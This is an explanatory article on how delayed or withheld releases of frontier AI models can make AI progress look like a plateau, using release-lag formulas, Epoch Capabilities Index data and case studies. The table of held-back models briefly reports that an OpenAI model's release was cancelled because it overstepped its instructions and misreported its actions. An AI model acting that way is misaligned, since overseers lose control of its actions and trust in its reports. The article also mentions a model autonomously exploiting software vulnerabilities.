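# Unreleased AI models and the risk of mistaking a pause in releases for a plateau

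## What a flat stretch in public AI releases can mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and most people know them through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Observers often track progress by plotting these products' test scores against their release dates. The plot shows only what companies have chosen to release. Companies train models, test them and use them internally for weeks or months before the public can use them, and they never release some models at all. If the newest products score about as well as earlier ones, the line goes flat, either because progress has slowed or because of companies' decisions about what to release and when. Observers can't tell which from the plot alone.

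### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the model gradually learns to predict billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material. Pretraining takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but doesn't yet work well as an assistant.

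In the next stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters judge some of those outputs, and a program can often check answers in mathematics and computer code. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web search tool and a filter for harmful requests, and deploy the whole system.

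Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or run research, and it normally comes before public release. Staff may already use an early version while post-training continues, so the moment at which a model is "finished" is somewhat arbitrary. The release lag is the time from the end of the main training run, a convenient starting point, to general release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each stayed internal for months. Companies use this period to test safety, measure ability and refine the model, so some lag is a sign of care and not evidence of concealment.

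### Released, withheld and undisclosed models

At any given time, the public frontier is the most capable model that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the most capable model that any developer has, released or not. A released model is open to general use. An unreleased model is withheld if its developer has announced or described it, and undisclosed if outsiders have not learned of its existence or capabilities from anyone. How much outsiders know about the gap between the two frontiers depends on whether the unreleased models are withheld or undisclosed.

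A company can withhold an AI model from release and still disclose how capable it is, though people often call both withheld and undisclosed models "secret". In April 2026, Anthropic decided to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive use. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, included a full table of its scores. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, against 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 97.6%, against 42.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 94.5%, against 91.3%, a smaller gap because Opus 4.6 had left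 little room for improvement.

Anyone who read the document could therefore put Mythos Preview on a chart of AI progress on the day of the announcement. But outsiders could not check the scores through ordinary use, which matters because the scores came from the company. For example, two of the three AI judges that graded the Olympiad proofs were Anthropic's own models. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. Outside evaluators did test the model before the announcement. In June, the company released a new model in two forms, one of them for general use with added safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

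Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its system card came out. During those weeks they worked with a model substantially stronger than anything the company sold.

Clear examples of undisclosed models are scarce, and the best are models that outsiders heard about late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's list included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. A fourth dated from 2022. METR's description made these models partly public, though a codename and a month give outsiders far less information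 than a table of scores would.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

People usually judge whether AI progress has flattened from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because once models score near 100% it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41 and explains that the index links them on one scale through models that have taken more than one of them.

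The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 on the index should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same two models should score about 39% and 59%. The same gain in capability can produce a large increase in score on one test and a modest increase on another,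 which is a good reason not to judge the pace of progress by one benchmark.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI created the index partly to reveal changes in the pace of progress, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method as a way to detect sudden accelerations.

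The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can rate only models with enough available benchmark scores. A withheld model can have an ECI value if its developer or an outside tester publishes results on the right benchmarks, but an undisclosed model cannot. A flat stretch in the ECI therefore means that published scores have stopped rising. It would take more evidence to show that developers' best internal models have also stopped improving.

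### Three causes of a flat line

If the best public score has hardly moved for some months, one possible cause is that capability itself has stalled. Developers are training new models with more computing power or new methods, but the results are not much better. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress could slow or plateau before 2030, for instance because data or energy runs short. They also consider it plausible that progress could continue at the present rate or accelerate dramatically.

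Another possibility is that companies are holding releases back. Their internal models keep improving, and the public trend catches up, perhaps in one jump, when they release one. Something similar happened with Mythos Preview, although public models in that case were improving steadily. Anthropic compared its models on its own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks, and fitted a straight line through its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose at about 13.6 points a year. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by a commenter under the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was about 1.0 point above that line, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At the old rate, 5.8 points is roughly five months of progress. Someone who plotted only the models on general sale would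 have concluded that the rate of progress had not changed. Mythos Preview is only one data point, however, and Anthropic described the error bars on its estimate as quite large, so this is limited evidence.

Finally, a company may have paused training on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Unlike a delayed release, a training pause also stops progress on the company's unreleased models. But it doesn't show how far the methods could go, and progress may resume at its former speed when the pause ends.

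These causes can look identical from outside, and they can occur together, as when one company pauses while another keeps a finished model to itself. Telling them apart requires evidence of whether large training runs took place, how the resulting models scored on internal tests, and why a company did not release them.

A plateau is a lasting stop or sharp slowing in the growth of the best models' capabilities, whether or not those models have been released. A false plateau signal is public evidence that looks like a plateau while the internal frontier is still advancing. A short, deliberate pause in development is not a plateau, because it does not last, and it does not produce a false plateau signal, because the internal frontier has stopped advancing. Still, an observer who took the pause as proof that the methods could yield no further gains would be making much the same mistake as one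 misled by a false plateau signal.

### The opposite errors

People warned about false plateaus can make the opposite mistake and assume general progress when an important input has stalled. A model's score depends on its pretraining, its post-training and the computing power it uses when it answers, so the score can rise even if one of these has stopped improving. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. They also say that larger pretraining runs continue to help, so their evidence does not show that pretraining has stalled. But if it did stall, the other sources of improvement could keep public scores rising for some time, and a forecast that assumed growth in every input would then be too high.

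The other error is to assume a hidden breakthrough without evidence. Companies do keep models back, but that doesn't show that any of those models is remarkable, even when public models look unimpressive. An undisclosed model by definition leaves no public trace, so the lack of a trace can't count against the claim that a breakthrough is hidden, and that claim needs positive support. Even people with full access to a model can overrate it at first, so outsiders with no access have little reason to be confident. In the first weeks of internal use, some claims circulated at Anthropic that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic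 adds that it looked only into the positive claims, so the check could not have found contributions that people had overlooked.

### Where the concern came from

Concern about unreleased models first focused on their dangers, and only later on the risk of misjudging the pace of progress. In January 2025 METR published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Most companies' safety policies at the time centred on testing a model before release. METR objected that this suits products that harm their buyers, such as cars and toys, but not a technology that can do harm before it is released. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it, and a model working as an agent could pursue aims that nobody intended. METR added that companies made these risks worse by keeping models secret until release. It asked for more openness about nonpublic models, while conceding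 that secrecy gives some protection against theft.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), published in April 2025 by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. The paper argues that companies might come to prefer this because the most valuable labour they could automate is that of their own researchers. A company with a model good enough to do this gains a lead, can use the model to extend it, and has little reason to sell the model to rivals. The public frontier might therefore fall further behind the internal one as models improve. This argument rests on incentives, and companies also have an incentive to release their models, since they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and want customers to pay for it. The paper acknowledges a significant information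 gap about how companies use models internally.

In August 2025, the AI policy researchers Delaney and Acharya came closest to addressing the question of pace. They argued that companies increasingly keep systems considerably ahead of the public ones internal, leaving policymakers "flying blind". Their leading example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and that OpenAI did not intend to release for months. OpenAI had announced the result, so in the terms used above the model was withheld but not undisclosed. Because this is one model with an outstanding result in one field, it is better evidence that a gap exists between internal and public systems than of how large that gap is.

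The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) lists as an evidence gap how little the public and policymakers know about how companies develop and evaluate the most advanced models, particularly those in internal use. It acknowledges that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information. A few outsiders have since seen more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June of that year, records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of risk.

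### Why a government would care

Officials decide when to write rules, how much to budget and how many technical staff to hire partly based on how fast they think AI is progressing. If they mistake a run of modest releases for a plateau, they may delay a testing requirement or let an evaluation team shrink, and then be unprepared for much stronger models. If they assume a hidden breakthrough, they may write rules for abilities that no model has. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early risks entrenching measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Mistaking a pause for a plateau makes waiting look safer than it is. Officials also can't easily correct this mistake themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a November 2026 post reprinted by ETV Bharat that because most research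 happens within the frontier companies, outside observers and policymakers find it difficult to get a strong sense of how fast AI progress is accelerating.

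## How delayed releases change the slope that outsiders see

Delaying releases changes the pace of AI progress that outsiders see only when the length of the delay changes. If companies keep every new model to themselves for six months and then release it, outsiders see progress six months late but at the right pace, because every model is equally late.

A short formula makes this exact. Write I(t) for the internal frontier at time t, in points on the ECI, and P(t) for the public frontier. If the public frontier is L(t) months old, then it equals the internal frontier of L(t) months ago:

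P(t) = I(t − L(t))

On the day a new best model comes out, L(t) is simply that model's release lag. After that it grows by one month for every month in which nobody releases anything better. If the internal frontier rises at a steady b points a year, differentiating gives the slope that outsiders see:

P′(t) = b(1 − L′(t))

Here L′(t) is the number of months by which the lag grows each month. The slope depends on this rate and not on the length of the lag.

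Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its estimate for the period since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, is 14 a year. I(t) below uses b = 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. Epoch AI measured these rates on models with published scores, so using them for the internal frontier assumes that the lag has been roughly steady.

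### Steady, growing and shrinking lags

A steady lag of six months hides 7.5 points at any moment, and the public line still rises by 15 points a year.

If the lag grows evenly from three months to nine over one year, L′ is 0.5 and the visible slope falls to 7.5 points a year, half the internal slope of 15. The hidden gap triples from 3.75 points to 11.25. If the companies then clear the backlog and bring the lag back to three months within a month, L′ is −6 for that month, the visible slope is seven times the internal one, and outsiders see a gain of 8.75 points. An observer could mistake the slowdown for a plateau and the jump for a breakthrough, even though internal progress was steady throughout.

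The longer a flat stretch lasts, the less plausible it is that delay alone explains it. Over any period T, the public gain is b(T − ΔL), where ΔL is the total change in the lag. If the lag grows from three months to nine, the result is a one-time loss of 7.5 points, which is half of one year's progress but only a sixth of three years' progress. For the public line to stay completely flat for two years, the lag would have to grow by two years.

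A shrinking lag makes progress look faster than it is. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck argues that competition has been pushing companies to release sooner. He puts the time between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release at about seven months, and doubts that OpenAI could hold back a leading model for that long today. But earlier releases alone are very unlikely to explain the rise from 8 points a year to 15. According to the formula, if the internal frontier had kept rising at 8 points a year, the lag would have had to shrink by 10.5 months every year to produce a visible 15, and a seven-month lag would have run out in the first year. Removing all seven months adds fewer than 5 points in total, while Epoch AI's best public score rose by 35 points between April 2024 and June 2026, compared with about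 17 at the old rate.

Like Stix and colleagues, Buck thinks a company that pulls clearly ahead would feel less pressure to release its models, and that its release lag would then start to grow.

### Releases come in steps

Companies release models on particular days, so the public frontier rises in steps and stays flat between releases, whatever is happening inside the companies. If a new best model comes out every four months, internal progress of 15 points a year appears to outsiders as a 5-point jump every four months, with no change in between.

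Epoch AI lists thirteen models that set a new high between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, one every 53 days on average. The longest wait ran from OpenAI's o1 on 17 December 2024 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, and the new model beat the old one by only 2 points. A line through those two models rises about 7 points a year. OpenAI released o3 sixteen days later, which raised the rate measured from o1 to about 13 points a year. The underlying research need not have changed in those sixteen days. Epoch AI gives 20 December 2024 as o3's publication date, almost four months before its release, so OpenAI had already announced o3 for most of the apparent slowdown.

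A much longer flat stretch came before reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. The formula fits that year equally well if the release lag grew by nearly a month per month or if progress really stalled. GPT-4's 90% interval is nine points wide, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

### Changes of pace behind a steady lag

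A constant release lag doesn't change a steady slope, but it delays when outsiders see the slope change. If the internal rate doubles from 15 points a year to 30 while the lag stays at six months, the public line keeps rising at 15 points a year for six months, because the models released in that time date from before the change. Meanwhile, the gap between the internal and public lines doubles from 7.5 points to 15. The public slope then rises to 30 points a year, and the gap stays at 15 points.

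This case has some basis in fact. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If such a company also took longer and longer to release its models, the two changes could cancel out. For example, if the internal rate is 30 and the lag grows by half a month each month, the visible slope is 15, the same as before the doubling, so outsiders would see no acceleration.

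Buck makes a related point: as progress speeds up, two months of inside information covers more and more, so a gap can stay the same length in months while growing in size. On a measure that grows by doubling, the gap widens even when the pace is steady. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A constant release delay doesn't change the horizon's doubling time, but the gap in hours doubles whenever the horizon does. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of one observer's best guesses at the start of April, put the 80% time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour and that of the best internal ones at a bit under two. If both doubled once more, the gap would grow from less than an hour to well over an hour, even if companies waited no longer to release their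 models.

A lag hides slowdowns in the same way. If internal progress stopped today, a six-month lag would keep the public line rising for another six months. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the new one, and that the company had released new versions of its models on 9 November. At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.7 points, while the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the best model in Epoch AI's table, is more than six points wide. Even a reader who knew about the pause would struggle to find it in the index, and its effect would appear only once the delayed model was released. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic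 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, so the effect may be smaller still.

### What six silent months are worth

Sometimes a company goes six months without releasing anything better than its last model, so outsiders have no new point to plot. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much to conclude from the gap, but they need three numbers to do so. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

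Say the prior chance that progress has stalled is 10%. If it has stalled, the chance of six silent months is 60%. It is below 100% because a company can still release a better product by other means, such as more post-training. If progress continues, the chance of six silent months is 20%, because a company may be testing a model, waiting for computing power or keeping a lead to itself. Out of 100 such situations, 10 are stalls, and 6 of those are silent. The other 90 are not stalls, and 18 of those are silent. So 6 of the 24 silences come from a stall:

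0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

Suppose an outsider starts with a 10% chance that a company's progress has stalled, and expects a stalled company to go quiet 60% of the time and a progressing one 20% of the time. Silence then raises the chance of a stall to 25%, a notable increase, but continued progress is still three times as likely. The result depends mostly on the ratio between the 60% and 20% figures. If progressing companies went quiet 40% of the time, the same silence would raise the chance only to 14%. Outsiders can narrow these estimates only with other kinds of evidence, such as a company's report to a government about the models it uses internally.

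Epoch AI's table suggests that long gaps between a company's improved models are fairly common. Elon Musk's xAI had no model in the table that beat Grok 4, released in July 2025, until Grok 4.20 seven months later. Meta's entries stop at Llama 4 Maverick, with 133 points in April 2025, and resume a year later with Muse Spark at 153. During that year, the best public score from any company rose by about 14 points, so a forecaster who had taken Meta's gap as evidence about AI in general, rather than about Meta, would have been badly wrong.

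One company withholding its models also has a limited effect on the public frontier, because both frontiers are the best of several companies' models. Amodei wrote in the same announcement that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and stops releasing models, while its closest rival keeps releasing with a three-month lag. The public frontier then trails the internal one by about five months. The public line shifts a few points below its earlier trend once, then rises at the old rate, provided the leader doesn't extend its lead.

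### Several companies silent at once

Silence from four leading companies at once would be stronger evidence of a stall than silence from one. This time I assume, more generously, that each company has a 30% chance of a silent six months even while its research goes well. If the four decide independently, the chance that all are silent together is 0.3 to the fourth power, or 0.8%. If progress has stalled for everyone and each has a 60% chance of silence, it is 13%. Joint silence is therefore sixteen times as likely under a stall as under continued progress, which raises a 10% prior probability of a stall to 64%. A single company's silence would raise it only to 18%. Six months without a new record from anyone would also exceed the longest wait since September 2024, which was three and a half months.

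The calculation multiplies the four chances together, and that is valid only if the companies' reasons for silence are unrelated. Add one more invented number, a 10% chance that the companies have agreed to hold back, and suppose that under an agreement all four go silent whether or not their methods still work. Silence from all four now has a chance of about 11% if progress continues:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.107

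The chance that all four companies stay silent is about 22% under a stall. That is now only twice the chance without a stall, down from sixteen times, so the probability of a stall is back at 18% and four silences are no stronger evidence than one. If outsiders know for certain that the companies have agreed to stay silent, the silence is no evidence of a stall, because all four would have been silent anyway.

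In September 2026 the leading companies came closer than before to having a shared reason to delay releases. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described how the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday. These endorsements didn't amount to an agreement, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX promised to have staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of their models by the end of 2026, and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place a month later. Those commitments don't require anyone to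 delay a release. But if several companies delayed releases that winter, preparing for the same deadline would be a shared explanation to check before concluding that AI progress had plateaued.

A law could link the companies' releases more closely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would, among other things, deliberately pace the frontier. WPXI quotes him as favouring a block on training or deploying models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a rule, several companies could reach the same threshold at about the same time and stop releasing models together, even though they had working methods and perhaps finished models. Even without an agreement or a law, a shortage of chips they all need or a security flaw in software they all use would have the same effect.

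When several AI companies stop releasing models at the same time, how strongly this suggests a plateau depends on how independent their decisions were. Public statements can help outsiders judge this. If a company announces a pause and gives a reason, outsiders who believe the reason can stop treating the lack of releases as evidence of a stall. But a company whose research had stalled would also have a motive to attribute the pause to caution.

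### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that a model is complete when its main training ends and then only waits for release. In practice, developers spend much of the lag on post-training, which adds abilities. Some of the 7.5 points that a six-month lag seems to hide may therefore not exist yet. If half of those six months goes into finishing the model, the hidden gap is closer to 3.75 points. Buck counts GPT-4's lag from the end of pretraining, which gives a longer lag than counting from the day the model was ready to sell. A gap calculated from the longer lag is an upper estimate.

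The public also may not get the strongest version of a model, however long it waits. A developer can train a large model, use its outputs to teach a smaller one, and sell the smaller one because it costs less to run. The formula then needs another term, S(t), for the shortfall between what the company has and what it sells:

P(t) = I(t − L(t)) − S(t)

A constant shortfall lowers the line without changing its slope, just as a constant lag does, but a growing shortfall flattens it. If the shortfall S(t) rises from 0 to 3 points over a year, outsiders see a 15-point gain as a 12-point gain, even if release dates don't change.

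The apparent rate of progress can also change when a company changes which versions it offers. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.7 in Epoch AI's table, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7. At 15 points a year, that 3-point gap equals more than two months of progress. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 161.1, and the table lists no Pro version of it. If we compare the best model from each release, OpenAI's score fell by 0.6 points. If GPT-5.6 Sol is the successor to the plain GPT-5.5, the like-for-like gain was 2.4 points in eleven weeks. The intervals around all these scores overlap, so neither figure is precise, but the two figures differ only because they compare different versions.

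Some models are never released, so the formula has no value of L for them. This causes little lasting error if the company releases a successor, because the public line then passes the missing model's level. But the formula fails completely if a company permanently stops releasing its best models. Delaney and Acharya think this may happen with some important systems, in which case the public frontier would keep falling further behind.

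The conversion from months to points is also rough. The lag in months and the gap in points are both public for one pair of frontiers, the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, four months should come to 5 points. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points, but the same rate gives less than 4. Part of the mismatch probably arises because both frontiers move in steps, so the gap depends on when it is measured. Epoch AI adds that its figure probably understates the true gap because closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

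## Models that were trained and held back, and why

Companies usually publish a model's release date but not the date its main training ended, so outsiders rarely know its release lag. For a few models, they can work out the lag, or a lower limit on it, from company statements, leaks and interviews.

| Model | Main training ended | Outsiders learned of it | General release | Lag | Reason given | Who supplied the account |
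|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | By March 2023 | March 2023, in a later version | 10 to 12 months | Safety research came first | Company; auditor lists a 2022 model |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | 7 months | Testing and refinement | Company |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | January to April 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | None | Company |
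| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | By November 2024 | By October 2024, from Anthropic's website | Never | No end | None from the company; others cite cost | Unnamed people |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, China) | November to December 2024 | December 2024 | December 2024 | Under 2 months | None | A rival's chief executive |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By 24 February 2026 | Late March 2026 | Partners only in April; a model of its class on 9 June | At least 3.5 months | Skill at cyberattack | Company, after a leak |
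| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | Not public | September 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | Open | Safety, for unreleased models in general | Company for the model, unnamed people for the reason |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Not public | 28 September 2026 | October release cancelled | Open | Overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions | Company |

Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. This is probably the unreleased 2022 model on METR's list. By the time Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, rivals had narrowed the gap, and GPT-4 came out the same month. As a result, Claude's release did little to advance the best publicly available AI, though it followed the longest delay of any model here that was eventually released.

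Some models are released soon after training. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, which puts the end of training two to five months before the model's release. He dated the training of DeepSeek-V3 to November and December 2024, and DeepSeek released it by the end of that year. The training dates are a competitor's estimate, but DeepSeek can't have waited long to release the model.

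An average of these lags would mean little. The starting points differ, since GPT-4's lag is measured from the end of pretraining and Mythos Preview's from the first day of wide internal use, a later stage of development. The unreleased models also have no finished lag to average, and leaving them out may exclude the longest lags. The finished lags can't support a trend either. They ran to seven months or more in 2022 and 2023, a few months in 2024, and at least three and a half months in 2026.

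### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic sells its models in three sizes, which from smallest to largest are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It released Claude 3 in all three sizes in March 2024 and then improved the smaller two, while promising on its website to release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. By October, some of its pages no longer included that promise. According to the chronology in The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October instead. On 11 November, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic still planned to have a 3.5 Opus, but he gave no date.

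Two days later Bloomberg published a story that also ran on NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found it better than the older Opus, but by less than it should have been given its size and the cost of building and running it. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had finished a first round of training in September on a large model called Orion, which fell short on coding questions that were not in its training data and looked like a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Three people familiar with the matter said that a coming version of Google's Gemini was below the company's expectations. The story suggested a shared cause, a shortage of new, high-quality text and code written by people.

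In December the research firm SemiAnalysis contradicted the part about Anthropic. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, wrote that 3.5 Opus had performed well and had improved as much as its extra training predicted. They wrote that Anthropic kept the model because it was worth more for training other models than as a product. A large model can write many answers to a programming task, and the ones that pass software tests can be used to train a smaller model. The large model can also score the smaller one's answers during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, Anthropic used 3.5 Opus in both ways to produce the October version of Sonnet. That version was much better than the June one and cost about the same to run, so few customers would have had reason to pay for Opus.

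The two accounts agree that by late 2024 Anthropic had a model better than any Opus it sold, and that the cost of running it counted against a release. They disagree about whether each extra unit of pretraining was improving models less than before. If Bloomberg's source was right, it was, and the missing Opus was a sign of a real slowdown in gains from that one input. If SemiAnalysis was right, the missing Opus falsely suggested a plateau, and part of the hidden gain reached the public through a cheaper model, Sonnet. Any remaining gap between Sonnet and the unreleased Opus would be the shortfall S in the earlier formula.

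Amodei's essay complicates the second account, in which 3.5 Opus was used to train 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that Anthropic had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way" that involved a larger or more expensive model, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial. The denial may not be complete. He was describing training that took place nine to twelve months before January 2025, which fits only the June version of Sonnet, whereas SemiAnalysis was writing about the October version. But "in any way" is broad, and if it covers both versions, 3.5 Opus was not used to train either. Even then, 3.5 Opus could have scaled well but cost too much to sell.

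Neither account has strong sourcing. Bloomberg's key sentence relies on one unnamed person, and SemiAnalysis named nobody, in an article that set out to rebut claims that scaling had failed. Scores for 3.5 Opus would do much to settle the matter, but Anthropic has not published any. Later progress doesn't settle it either. Epoch AI's index rose quickly from September 2024, but much of the new effort went into reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Amodei described as so early on its curve that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought huge gains. That could have lifted scores whether or not pretraining was slowing. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* called the SemiAnalysis article illuminating but still reported that Orion's improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Even if every fact in Bloomberg's story was right, a reader who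 concluded from it that AI progress as a whole was levelling off would have been wrong.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Before letting staff use Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review. The model stayed undisclosed for a month, until a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software exposed nearly 3,000 internal files (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model. On 7 April it announced Mythos Preview and opened it to partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on general sale. This was 15 weeks after staff started using Mythos Preview, which is equivalent to about 4 points of progress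 on the ECI at a rate of 15 points a year.

Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview for safety reasons. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The partners' results support the concern. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* quotes the company's count of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found by 22 May, though finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it and nobody has independently checked the total.

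Anthropic held the model back by choice, however. It said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it judged those risks to be low. Other considerations, most obviously cost, could therefore have played a part. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. R&D World argued that a shortage of computing power probably shaped the decision as well. OpenAI had just closed its video service Sora to free chips for other work, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from running third-party agent software on their plans, and Anthropic's chat service had been up only 98.73% of the time over 90 days.

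The June release fits both explanations, because the safeguards and the price changed together. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The price per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) had fallen 60% in nine weeks, from $25 for input and $125 for output to $10 and $50, according to Quartz (2026). In 2025, Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which would cut costs by only about a fifth in that time. Anthropic may have found unusual savings or set the first price high to ration scarce chips.

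Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same day, at the same price and on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to everybody, but Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. Cost can't explain that difference. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later version is still limited to vetted security teams and life scientists. Safety therefore explains who may use the model with fewer safeguards. It probably doesn't account for the whole delay, because the drafts suggest that a cheaper version would have had to come first in any case.

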